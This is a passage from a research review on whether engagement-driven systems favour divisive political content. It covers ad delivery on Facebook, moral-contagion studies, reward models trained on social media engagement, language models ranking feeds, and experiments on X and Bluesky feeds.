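None of these experiments tested whether the successful targeted messages were more hostile. The finding that one characteristic is enough for targeting may matter more to that question than the size of the benefit. A campaign that knows which party voters prefer can send supporters an attack and hide it from opponents, without a psychological profile of each voter. Many American states record party preference when people register to vote.

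### Asking supporters for money

Fundraising is closer than persuasion to the conditions under which the theory of strategic extremism predicts hostile messages. Fundraising emails go mostly to supporters, opponents rarely see them, and a recipient who dislikes one can delete it. The campaign counts the money from those who respond and may hardly notice those who don't. It can also send each version of an email to thousands of people and learn within hours which raised the most.

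Campaigns already use this kind of testing to find manipulative tactics. In *Manipulative Tactics Are the Norm in Political Emails* (2023), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues studied more than 300,000 emails from the 2020 American election cycle. Senders commonly used sensational subject lines and pressure to get people to open their messages, and refined these tactics by testing different versions.

A fundraising email can be manipulative without being divisive. "Final notice: your membership expires at midnight" may be dishonest, but it does not attack anyone. "They hate families like yours, so give $10 before midnight" is both manipulative and divisive. A system trained on donations could learn to use the deadline, the accusation of hatred or both, and the total raised would not show which had worked.

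Mia Costa's finding that partisan attacks bring politicians donations is some evidence that hostility itself raises money. But a politician who makes a famous attack also gets free television coverage, which could account for some of the money. A stronger test would be to send some supporters an appeal containing an attack and others the same appeal without it.

Research on charitable giving suggests caution about the effects of emotional language in general. *Sensed but Not Told* describes recent experiments in which chatbots discussed charitable giving with people. Changing the chatbots' emotional language or apparent personality altered how much people trusted them, but had no consistent effect on donations. Political fundraising could work differently, because potential donors to a charity may have no opponents to be angry with.

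### Paying more to reach the other side

Adverts are still easier than chatbots to use on a large scale. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate that persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods, but traditional methods currently reach more people. However, a campaign doesn't fully control who sees its adverts online.

On Facebook, an advertiser supplies an advert, a target audience, a budget and an objective. If the objective is "reach", Facebook tries to show the advert to as many people as possible. If it is "traffic", Facebook tries to show it to people who are likely to click. Each time there is space to show an advert to someone in the target audience, Facebook runs an automatic auction between the adverts that could fill it. The auction takes account of the advertisers' bids and Facebook's estimate of how relevant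 each advert is to that person.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, tested how advert delivery affects political campaigns. They spent about $13,700 on adverts, some copied from the campaigns of Trump and the left-wing Democrat Bernie Sanders, and others that neutrally encouraged people to vote. The adverts ran at the same time, with the same budgets and target audiences. When they targeted registered voters in North Carolina and asked the platform to optimise for clicks, about 69% of the people who saw the Sanders advert were Democrats, compared with 47% for the neutral advert and 39% for Trump's.

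The system delivered each candidate's advert more readily to that candidate's own side, even when the researchers asked it only to maximise reach. When they aimed both adverts at conservatives, the Sanders advert reached 4,772 people on the first day and the Trump advert 7,588. A thousand showings cost $15.39 for Sanders and $10.98 for Trump. The pattern reversed with a liberal audience. By the end of a week-long test, the Sanders advert had cost about $21 per thousand liberal users reached, and the Trump advert more than $40.

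Users' reactions to the adverts can't fully explain these differences, because Facebook judged at least partly in advance which side an advert belonged to. In another test, the researchers ran adverts that looked identical and took every user to the same voter registration advice. The links led only Facebook's automated page checker to different websites. When the checker received Sanders's campaign site, reaching the same number of conservatives cost 1.5 times as much as when it received Trump's.

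The effect was weaker with larger audiences and absent among people who had donated to campaigns, perhaps because Facebook knew less about their politics. Ali and colleagues could measure only their own adverts, which had small budgets, although an earlier analysis found that 82% of political adverts on Facebook cost less than $100.

These 2019 Facebook prices gave campaigns a financial reason to advertise to their own side. Showing an advert to the other side cost 40% more ($15.39 against $10.98), so each showing had to help the campaign 40% more to be equally good value. For some campaigns, it might have. *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025) uses an economic model of how voters learn about their own preferences, and finds that under some realistic assumptions a campaign does best by targeting groups that favour its opponent.

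Delivery can also distort the tests that campaigns use to choose messages. Suppose that 3% of supporters and 0.5% of other people click on a divisive advert, while 2% of supporters and 1.5% of others click on a moderate one. If half of each advert's audience are supporters, both have a click rate of 1.75%. But if the platform learns to show the divisive advert to an audience that is 80% supporters, its click rate rises to 2.5%. The divisive advert would then appear clearly more effective to the campaign, even though the two do equally well when half the audience are supporters. Survey tests like Swayable's avoid this problem because they assign adverts at random.

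### Advert delivery since 2019

Political adverts also reached uneven audiences in more recent data. Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026), in *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, studied over 110,000 Facebook and Instagram adverts from the 2024 European elections. They compared populist parties' adverts with those of other parties, allowing for differences in content, timing, country and targeted age groups. None of the adverts in the main comparison targeted men or women specifically.

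For populist adverts, the gap between men's and women's shares of the audience was 6.2 percentage points further towards men, equivalent to going from an audience of 50% men to one of about 53%. Some unadjusted differences were much larger. In Sweden, men made up 71% of the audience for far-right adverts, and women made up 56% of the audience for far-left ones.

Populist parties in Europe already have mostly male voters, so this is consistent with a system that sends adverts to people who resemble a party's existing supporters. *The Thin Ideology of Populist Advertising on Facebook* (2023) cites similar results from Italy, where parties' anti-immigration adverts reached people close in age and gender to their own voters. Both findings are observational, so they can't rule out targeting by the parties or other differences between the adverts. The European study also measured the audience's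 gender, and did not record whether a party's hostile adverts reached more sympathetic people than its mild ones.

Meta stopped selling political adverts in the European Union in October 2025, when new EU rules on them took effect, but it continued to sell them in the United States. If a campaign used AdLlama, Meta's advert-writing model described earlier, one automated system would propose wording that attracts clicks and another would find the people most likely to respond. Meta tested AdLlama on advertisers in general, and the published results don't show how the model affects political language.

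### The drafts that lost

Campaigns keep the vast majority of their experiments private. Hewitt and colleagues could publish the ones they studied because Swayable's contracts allowed it to share data with academics. No comparable public archive appears to exist for fundraising tests, or for models that campaigns have trained on clicks and donations.

Public collections such as Meta's Ad Library are of limited help because they contain the adverts that ran but not the drafts that lost in testing. If a campaign's adverts become more hostile during an election, outsiders can't tell whether testing favoured hostility or staff wrote more hostile drafts.

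Even published experiments seldom measure how an advert changes people's feelings about the other side. One exception is the study by Argyle and colleagues, which measured regard for political opponents as well as opinions on policy and found only weak and inconsistent effects. Its messages gave reasoned arguments to people who disagreed, and a fundraising appeal to supporters might have quite different effects.

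## What engagement rewards: evidence from posts and platform records

Campaigns keep most of their tests private, but anyone can see how many likes and shares a public post has received. Researchers use these counts to study which kinds of post get more engagement, and so what a system trained on engagement would probably learn. On Facebook and X, posts that mention the other political side tend to spread further. But the styles that get the most likes can be very different from those that get the most shares, and both can vary widely between platforms.

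### Moral and emotional words

The best-known early result comes from Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*. They collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and checked each for words on two lists, one moral and one emotional. "Duty" is only on the moral list and "fear" only on the emotional one. Words on both lists, such as "hate", are classed as "moral-emotional".

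Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 19% more retweets for tweets about gun control, 17% more for same-sex marriage and 24% more for climate change, after controlling for the user's follower count and for links and pictures. If the effects multiply, at an average of 20% per word, a tweet with three such words would get about 73% more retweets than a similar tweet with none. Purely moral words made almost no difference, and purely emotional words were associated with more retweets on two of the three topics.

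The link between moral-emotional words and retweets doesn't show that hostility spreads. When the researchers separated positive from negative words, each positive moral-emotional word in a tweet about same-sex marriage was associated with 92% more retweets, and each negative one with 13% fewer. Many people were celebrating at the time with the hashtag #lovewins. In tweets about climate change, negative words were associated with more retweets than positive ones. The word lists also can't identify whether a tweet has a target. Moral-emotional words appear in a sample tweet that attacks gay marriage as "a diabolical, evil lie", but also in one that attacks no one and says that fighting climate change is fighting hunger.

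Moral-emotional words increased retweets more among people on the author's own side than among people on the other side. The difference was about 20% per word for tweets about gun control and 34% for tweets about climate change. A system trained on retweets would therefore learn mainly from people who already agree with the author.

*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* summarises one explanation for why moral-emotional posts spread. People share them to show loyalty to their group, the words attract attention, and likes and ranking algorithms amplify both tendencies. Only the last part depends on how the platform works.

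### Failed and successful replications

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same method to six other collections of tweets, on subjects such as COVID-19, Brexit and the #MeToo movement. Before adjusting for other factors, they found that tweets with more moral-emotional words were shared more in only two of the six. One of those two effects disappeared when they made the adjustments that Brady and colleagues had used.

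They then counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. These letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words did in five. People don't retweet posts because they contain these letters. Longer tweets contain more of every letter, which may partly explain the correlation, but the broader problem is that almost anything can correlate with sharing in a collection this large and varied.

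A reward model trained on old posts learns whatever predicts engagement, whether or not it causes engagement. If angry posts got more engagement only because they were about popular topics, a language model trained to score well on that reward model could still adopt an angry tone.

Later work supports a smaller effect than the original 20%. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study on 849,266 messages, with methods fixed in advance, and found 15% more sharing per word. It also combined 27 studies from five laboratories and found an average of 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. Fixing the methods in advance stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the strongest result, but it can't rule out other causes, such as the topic of a post.

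Better language tools have not settled the size of the effect. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (Cheng, Rice and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rescore the nine collections of posts from the two original studies. After rescoring, moral language was associated with more sharing in seven of them, and the ratio for gun control rose from 0.98 to 3.73, where 1 means no relationship. However, the comparison seems to mix two measures. The older figures for gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change match the 2017 study's figures for purely moral words, while those for COVID-19 and the Mueller report match the figures for moral-emotional words. The language model also agreed with human readers about whether a post contained moral language only 72% of the time, compared with 68% to 70% for the word lists.

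### Mentions of the other side

Mentioning the other party predicts sharing better than emotional language does. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.73 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news organisations and members of Congress. They counted the names of each side's politicians and about ten labels for each side, such as "leftist" or "conservative".

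| Each additional word of this kind | Change in shares |
|---|---|
| Refers to the other side | +67% |
| Negative emotion | +14% |
| Moral-emotional | +10% |
| Refers to the author's own side | +5% (not significant) |
| Positive emotion | −5% |

The effect of mentioning the other side was 41% per word for news organisations and 99% for members of Congress. It was about as strong for conservatives as for liberals, and as strong on Facebook as on Twitter. Mentioning their own side reduced retweets for members of Congress.

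Despite the paper's title, the researchers counted mentions of the other side, not animosity towards it. Some of the most popular posts were therefore not divisive in the sense used here. One by a liberal news organisation simply announced that President Trump had been impeached. Another, by a conservative organisation, mocked Joe Biden's "latest brain freeze", which is an attack on a politician and not on the people who vote for him.

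Facebook reactions provide some evidence about tone. Each word about the other side went with 2.2 times as many "angry" reactions, and each word about the author's own side went with 1.6 times as many "love" reactions. Many of the popular posts were therefore probably hostile, or at least reported something that made readers angry. General labels such as "leftist" had a larger effect (91% per word) than the names of members of Congress (43%), so the result doesn't depend only on a few notorious politicians. But Rathje and colleagues could not see who was sharing the posts, and most of their data came from the years before the 2020 election, an unusually bitter time in American politics.

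### Different rewards for likes and shares

With word counts, researchers test a few features they chose in advance. Törnberg instead trained reward models on the full text of posts, as a developer might, and then examined what the models had learned. He used about 813,000 posts from X, 500,000 from Bluesky and 950,000 from Mastodon. Bluesky lets users choose between feeds. Mastodon is a network of independently run servers with mostly chronological feeds and no central system that ranks posts by engagement.

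Accounts with many followers get more likes whatever they write, and posts get more engagement at some times than others. Törnberg therefore first predicted each post's engagement from its author's follower count and the hour, weekday and month it was posted. He subtracted this prediction from the actual figure (both on a logarithmic scale) and trained a model to predict the remainder from the text alone.

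On posts the models had not seen, the correlation between predicted and actual likes was 0.31 on X and 0.59 on Mastodon. For shares on X it was 0.36, but people often share a post because of the article it links to. When Törnberg retrained the model on posts without links, the correlation fell to 0.24.

He then used automated classifiers to score posts for 85 features, and calculated how each feature correlated with the predicted reward after adjusting for things like length, hashtags and number of followers. In the table, "affinity" means that a post expresses shared interests or a shared outlook. An "identity attack" is hostility towards people because of a group they belong to, so it is the closest of these features to a divisive message.

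| Feature of the post | Shares on X, no links | Views on X | Shares on Mastodon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affinity | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| Reasoning | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.18 |
| Nuance | −0.15 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Insult | about +0.11 | close to zero | +0.04 |
| Identity attack | about +0.11 | close to zero | +0.06 |

Respect had one of the most negative correlations with shares on X, at −0.21. Personal stories had a correlation of −0.22 with shares on X but +0.19 with likes, so a system trained on shares there would learn to avoid personal stories, while one trained on likes would learn to use them. On all three platforms, posts that expressed personal stories, affinity, respect or compassion tended to get more likes. On Bluesky, posts with a neutral tone and little emotion tended to get more shares.

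These correlations are small. All 85 features together explained only 11% of the differences in the model's predictions for shares of X posts without links, and the predictions explained about 6% of the differences in actual sharing. Most of what makes a post spread on X is something else, such as its topic, its timing or luck. But training can turn a small advantage into a large change if it repeats the selection often enough, as the selection formula showed.

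The Mastodon results suggest that ranking algorithms don't fully explain which posts get likes. Mastodon has no central algorithm that promotes popular posts, yet text predicted likes better there than on X or Bluesky. Its users also slightly rewarded identity attacks and insults. However, the comparison can't show what X would look like without its algorithm, because the two platforms have different users who discuss different things. The Bluesky posts also come from an earlier period than most of the X posts.

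Even on a single platform, follower count is a poor measure of how many people saw a post. If X's ranking system already shows insulting posts to more people, those posts will get more shares even if each reader is no more likely to share them. A new model trained on these records would then learn what the old system promoted as well as what users prefer. Only experiments that change what people see can separate the two effects.

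The classifiers can also misread dialect and quotation, so a post that repeats an insult to complain about it may count as insulting. Törnberg uses the scores to describe the reward models and relies on patterns that appear across several related features.

### A limit to toxicity

More abuse doesn't always bring more engagement. Törnberg sorted posts into ten equal groups by their score on Perspective, a Google tool that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. On X, the predicted reward for likes rose up to the sixth group, where the average score was about 0.14, and then fell. On Bluesky, it peaked at about 0.31. These peaks are above the toxicity of most ordinary posts but far below that of the most abusive ones. On Mastodon, the most toxic group had the highest predicted reward, but it contained few highly toxic posts.

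On X, the 1% of posts with the highest predicted reward for likes and shares combined were less toxic than posts overall, with a median toxicity of 0.039 compared with 0.065. Very toxic posts may put readers off, attract moderators or concern subjects that interest few people.

Training a system on likes would therefore do little to reward outright abuse, but it could still teach the system to sneer. A filter that blocks only the worst posts would miss the level of toxicity that earns the most likes.

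### Rewriting neutral statements for engagement

Törnberg also tested what happens when a reward model chooses between drafts. He wrote nine neutral statements about everyday life, news and public institutions. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini rewrote each one in eight styles: sensational, angry, conflictual, populist, moralized, personal, positive and informational. For each platform, a reward model trained on combined likes and shares picked the version with the highest predicted engagement.

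He ran the test twice. In the strict version, a rewrite had to stay close to the original in meaning and share many of its words. In the loose version, it had to keep to the topic but could change the emphasis.

| Platform | Gain in predicted reward, strict | Gain, loose |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.087 | 0.396 |
| Bluesky | 0.095 | 0.457 |
| Mastodon | 0.098 | 0.591 |

The gain was four to six times as large when the rewrites could drift from the original meaning. These looser rewrites were more personal on all three platforms and were more often written on behalf of a group. Moral and emotional language increased most on Mastodon, and rudeness increased most on Bluesky and X.

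One original statement said that participants could submit written comments during a consultation. The model for X selected a version in which the speaker announces their own comment and adds that "they can't ignore us if enough voices show up". Another original statement was about a parliamentary review of a housing plan, and the model for Mastodon selected a version in which the speaker says it is "infuriating that our homes and futures are being bargained over". Both versions introduce a wronged "us", and the first also introduces an unnamed "they". This is close to populist rhetoric, but neither version presents a particular social group as an enemy.

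The choice of signal may have kept the rewrites fairly mild. People like posts more often than they share them, so likes probably dominated the combined score. On each platform, the text predicted the combined score almost exactly as well as it predicted likes alone. Personal stories attract likes, and the winning version for X was written in the first person. A more hostile version might have won if the model had been trained only on shares of X posts without links, but Törnberg did not test this.

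The set of styles also matters because five of the eight were heated, so even a random choice would often have made the text more heated. The strict rules probably excluded many of the heated versions, because it is hard to make a sentence about a consultation sound furious without changing its words.

The test shows which direction the reward models push in, but not what politicians do. Nobody posted the rewrites, so the gains are predictions, and the models had learned from ordinary posts, not text another model wrote to order. Politicians also have reputations to protect and may care about things that bring no likes. The test is a better guide to a simple automated system that writes several drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, although nine statements are too few to estimate how often it would choose a divisive draft.

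### How people learn from likes

People can also learn from engagement. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million of their tweets. When users received more likes and retweets for expressing outrage, they became more likely to express it later. Two experiments with 240 people in total supported this conclusion.

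This resembles reinforcement learning, with a person in place of the model, but people also copied the habits of those around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, users responded less to likes and shares because they could already see what was normal. Outraged messages, like other angry messages, don't always have to target a group.

A recommender that writes nothing can still make divisive messages more common if people learn from its rewards to write more hostile posts, because it then has more of them to recommend. Törnberg cites interviews and fieldwork in which online creators guess at a platform's rules from their own metrics and adjust what they make. Some come to see even hostile reactions as a sign of success.

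Facebook is the best-known political example. In January 2018 it announced, in a post titled "Bringing People Closer Together", that its feed would give more weight to what it called meaningful social interactions, such as comments and reactions. Rathje and colleagues point out that posts about the other political side attracted especially many comments and angry reactions, so the change may have promoted them.

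The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, based on internal Facebook documents, that the new formula gave one point for a like and five for a reaction such as "angry". In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers described what political parties in Poland had told the company. One party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80%, and explicitly attributed the rise to the change in the algorithm.

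This is unusually direct evidence that political professionals adjust their messages to a ranking formula. But it is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party has an interest in blaming Facebook for its tone. The figures also don't show how many of the new posts attacked a social group, because negative posts include ordinary criticism of a rival's policies.

According to press reports that Rathje and colleagues cite, an internal Facebook team warned in 2018 that the company's algorithms "exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". Facebook also found that posts users rated as "bad for the world" got more engagement. When it tested showing fewer of them, engagement fell, and it decided not to adopt the change.

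### Language models that choose posts without engagement data

A system might favour divisive posts even if nobody has trained it on engagement. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial language models to choose posts for a feed: OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In each trial, a model received the text of 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit, without the writers' names or the number of likes, and picked ten.

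The researchers used six instructions. In one, they asked the model for the posts that would get the most likes, shares and comments, and in another, for the most informative posts. The neutral instruction began with just "Rank these posts", but in all six the researchers then asked the model to put the most relevant posts first.

All three models tended to choose posts that scored higher for polarization, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average increase was 0.208 with the neutral instruction, 0.157 when the models were asked for engaging posts and 0.149 when they were asked for informative ones. Only a request for posts that would provoke thought or debate produced a larger increase than the neutral instruction, at 0.231. Because the models had no engagement data, Pagan and colleagues attribute these preferences to the text the models were first trained on and to later training to make them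 helpful and safe.

However, the polarization score may largely measure whether a post is about the news. The researchers produced it with a model from a family designed to identify the topics of tweets. In the posts they started with, the average polarization score on each platform was almost the same as the share of posts about news and social issues: 0.45 and 45% on X, 0.80 and 78% on Bluesky, and 0.82 and 82% on Reddit.

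Polarization and the share of news posts also rose together when the models chose posts. With the neutral instruction, polarization rose by 0.21 and the news share by an average of 22 percentage points. With the engagement instruction, they rose by 0.16 and 17 points. The models may have picked news as more relevant than posts about daily life. That could still expose readers to more hostility, but it isn't evidence that the models pick the more divisive of two political posts.

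The results for toxicity are more convincing because the researchers measured it with a separate tool built for the purpose. When the models were asked to choose engaging posts, the average toxicity score rose by 0.14 for Claude, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.03 for GPT-4o Mini. When they were asked for informative posts, it fell by 0.10 for Claude and Gemini and by 0.06 for GPT-4o Mini. The models had apparently learned in training that toxic posts attract attention, and they used this when asked for engaging posts.

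These models are one or more generations old, and they received at most the first 200 characters of each post. They also selected posts for a general audience, whereas a real feed adapts to each user. But companies already use language models to select posts. Pagan and colleagues cite reports that X began using its Grok model to rank posts in late 2025, and that Bluesky has introduced an app in which Claude builds a feed from a user's description. A user who asks such an app for "posts that get people talking" could receive more toxic posts than one who asks to be kept informed, even if the app has never recorded a click.

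## Experiments on live feeds: what ranking shows people and what it does to them

Experiments on live feeds can separate what readers favour from what a ranking system has already promoted. Researchers either change people's feeds or compare what someone would see with and without the platform's ranking.

Experiments on live feeds have tested whether engagement ranking shows people more divisive posts, and whether seeing more of these posts makes people more hostile. On Twitter (now X), engagement ranking probably did show people more divisive posts. Moving hostile posts up or down people's feeds slightly changed their feelings towards the other party, but researchers detected no change in affective polarization when they switched a platform's whole ranking system on or off.

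### What Twitter's ranking added

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each participant's engagement-based feed, while covering the screen so that the participant couldn't read them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed in random order.

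If a tweet was political, participants said which way it leaned and whether its author was expressing anger, frustration or hostility towards a person or group on the opposite side. The researchers then calculated

effect = average of (E − C) / standard deviation of C,

where E is the average rating of a user's engagement-based tweets and C is the average rating of their chronological ones. For hostility, the effect was 0.24. If hostility in chronological feeds follows a bell curve, this is enough to move a typical feed to about the 59th percentile. GPT-4 also rated the tweets, with broadly similar results.

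Part of this increase may come from the ranking showing more political tweets. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in their preprint that non-political tweets counted as containing no hostility, so the score would rise with more political tweets even if those were no more hostile than usual. But among political tweets alone, the tweeters' anger was also 0.75 standard deviations higher in the engagement-based feed. The question about hostility also covered attacks on individual politicians, which are not divisive in the sense used here.

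The comparison also can't isolate the effect of post order, because Twitter's ranked feed included posts from accounts the user didn't follow. Some of the extra hostility may have come from those accounts.

Participants also said how each political tweet made them feel about people on the left and on the right. Tweets from the engagement-based feed made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08. They answered straight after reading each tweet, so the results don't show whether the feelings lasted. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

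### Asking people what they want to see

If divisive posts appeal mainly to impulse, people should choose fewer of them when asked what they want. Milli and colleagues tested this by asking participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, participants rated the engagement-based tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the engagement-based political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets.

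The researchers then built a third feed from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based feed.

However, almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, so a Democrat, for example, would see fewer tweets insulting Democrats. The share of political tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side overall.

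These results only partly fit the theory that engagement-based ranking exploits impulses people regret. People said they did not want some of the political tweets Twitter picked for them, but they seem to have wanted the attacks on their opponents even when they had time to think. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the engagement-based and stated-preference feeds in how the tweets made people feel about either side.

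They contrast this with an earlier study of Facebook, in which ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to posts from their own racial or religious group. People may favour their own group more automatically when it is defined by race or religion and more deliberately when it is political. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, also compare X's feed with what its users say they value and trace the mismatch to tensions in what those users engage with.

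The stated-preference feed was a simulation that nobody scrolled through, and it drew on a very small pool of tweets. Twitter had already picked about half of them for engagement. Polite posts from the other side may have been too rare for anyone to choose. In a variation, when a reader wanted two tweets equally, the researchers ranked the less hostile one higher. This tie-break greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. It had a lot of influence because the scale had only three values, so many tweets tied.

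### Later feeds on X and Bluesky

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected larger samples from X in the summer of 2023 for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Their browser extension saved the first 100 posts each participant would see in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological one. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed.

The algorithmic feed was slightly more political (50.2% of posts against 46.5%), with more posts from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%) and far fewer from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%). Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. The researchers classified posts by political leaning and type of account but did not report how hostile the posts were, although activists may well attack their opponents more than newspapers do.

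A company can adjust its ranking for reasons other than engagement, so the conservative tilt doesn't show that engagement naturally favours conservatives. Gauthier and colleagues note that the results may depend on the owner's preferences, and Elon Musk had bought Twitter the previous year. They also cite earlier research that found a right-wing tilt in Twitter's algorithm long before he bought it.

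An independent trial on Bluesky avoids this problem because the researchers controlled the ranking. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes the eight-week trial, in which William Brady and colleagues gave about 2,000 users different feeds. The engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage. After an election during the trial, it also showed users 57.3% more political posts than a chronological feed did, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*.

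Users of the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other political side. They could have come to believe this without becoming more hostile themselves. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

### Switching a feed's ranking off

During the 2020 American election, academics led by Andrew Guess worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes. According to Milli and colleagues, they measured affective polarization at various points between two weeks and three months after the change.

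Related Meta experiments on Facebook changed how many reshared posts people saw, or how much they saw from sources that shared their politics. Neither change had a detectable effect on political beliefs or polarization.

These results are evidence against the idea that feed ranking keeps people polarized from day to day. They are weaker evidence about whether it polarized them in the first place, because the participants had already been using Facebook and Instagram. Someone who learned to distrust the other party over several years might not unlearn it in three months.

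### Switching it on

Because X users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, Gauthier and colleagues could test the effects of switching in either direction. About three quarters of the participants were using the algorithmic feed at the start, and the rest were using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

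The table shows how switching feeds changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
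| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four changes from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none from switching it off are. The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

This is a change in political opinion. The researchers measured hostility separately, by combining feeling thermometer ratings of Democrats and Republicans with people's party loyalties. Switching the algorithm on changed the combined measure by −0.004 standard deviations, and switching it off changed it by 0.002. Neither result is statistically significant, and the P value for switching it on implies a margin of error of only about 0.04. The measure might still miss a small change in warmth, because it includes party loyalty and people rarely switch party in seven weeks.

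Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-way effect on opinions to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some people began to follow them. By the end of the experiment, the share of posts by conservative accounts in chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for those who had not. Switching the algorithm off doesn't undo this, because a chronological feed still shows posts from the accounts people followed after finding them through the algorithm.

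A chronological feed therefore doesn't show what people would see if they had never used an algorithmic one. Someone who has used an algorithmic feed for five years may have discovered many of the accounts in their chronological feed through it. The comparison by Milli and colleagues has the same problem, so it probably understates the total effect of ranking.

The one-way effect may have another explanation. People who were already using the chronological feed had chosen it, since the algorithmic one was the default. They were older and more educated, and used X more often. Weighting the two groups to match on such characteristics did not remove the difference in effect, but the groups may have differed in ways the survey did not cover, such as how strongly they react to unfamiliar posts.

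### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, November 2025), Piccardi and colleagues directly changed the amount of hostility in people's feeds. The 1,256 participants used X for ten days through a browser extension, which left their feeds unchanged for the first three. A language model then checked each political post for the eight warning signs mentioned earlier, and posts with at least four counted as hostile. These made up about 11% of what participants had been seeing.

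The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with a separate control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number that people saw by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised the number by 23%. The added posts matched the reader's politics, so a Democrat would see more attacks on Republicans.

The table compares each group with its own control group. All the figures are points on scales from 0 to 100.

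| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while using the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

These detailed figures come from the preprint by Piccardi and colleagues. *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith's account of the published version, also reports a shift of more than two points.

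Two degrees is a small change for one person, but Piccardi and colleagues estimate that Americans' feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by that much. The estimates are imprecise. For people who saw fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on warmth after the experiment runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The evidence is more convincing because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. About three quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience, so they probably weren't just giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

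The effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant in the final survey, and the researchers did not check whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the day after the experiment.

A few posts may be enough to produce these effects. The average participant saw 158 posts a day, of which about 17 were hostile. The first experiment therefore removed roughly 15 hostile posts a day, and the second added about four. The effects were similar in size, so adding a hostile post might matter more than removing one, though the estimates are too uncertain to establish this.

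### Did hostile posts increase engagement?

Piccardi and colleagues detected no significant change in engagement, although people liked and shared a smaller percentage of posts when they saw fewer hostile ones and a larger percentage when they saw more, as critics of social media would expect. With fewer hostile posts, people liked 4.15% of posts compared with 4.96%, and shared 0.46% compared with 0.74%. With more hostile posts, they liked 5.46% compared with 4.48%, and shared 1.07% compared with 0.52%.

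The experiment was too small to rule out effects on engagement that would matter to a company, since a sharing rate can double without the difference being statistically significant. The researchers think any effect is probably small. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

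If the increase is real, political content may have caused it rather than hostility. Every post the extension added was political, and political posts in general drew more engagement than other posts. To separate the effect of hostility from that of political content, researchers would need to replace hostile political posts with moderate ones on the same subjects.

### Hiding toxic posts

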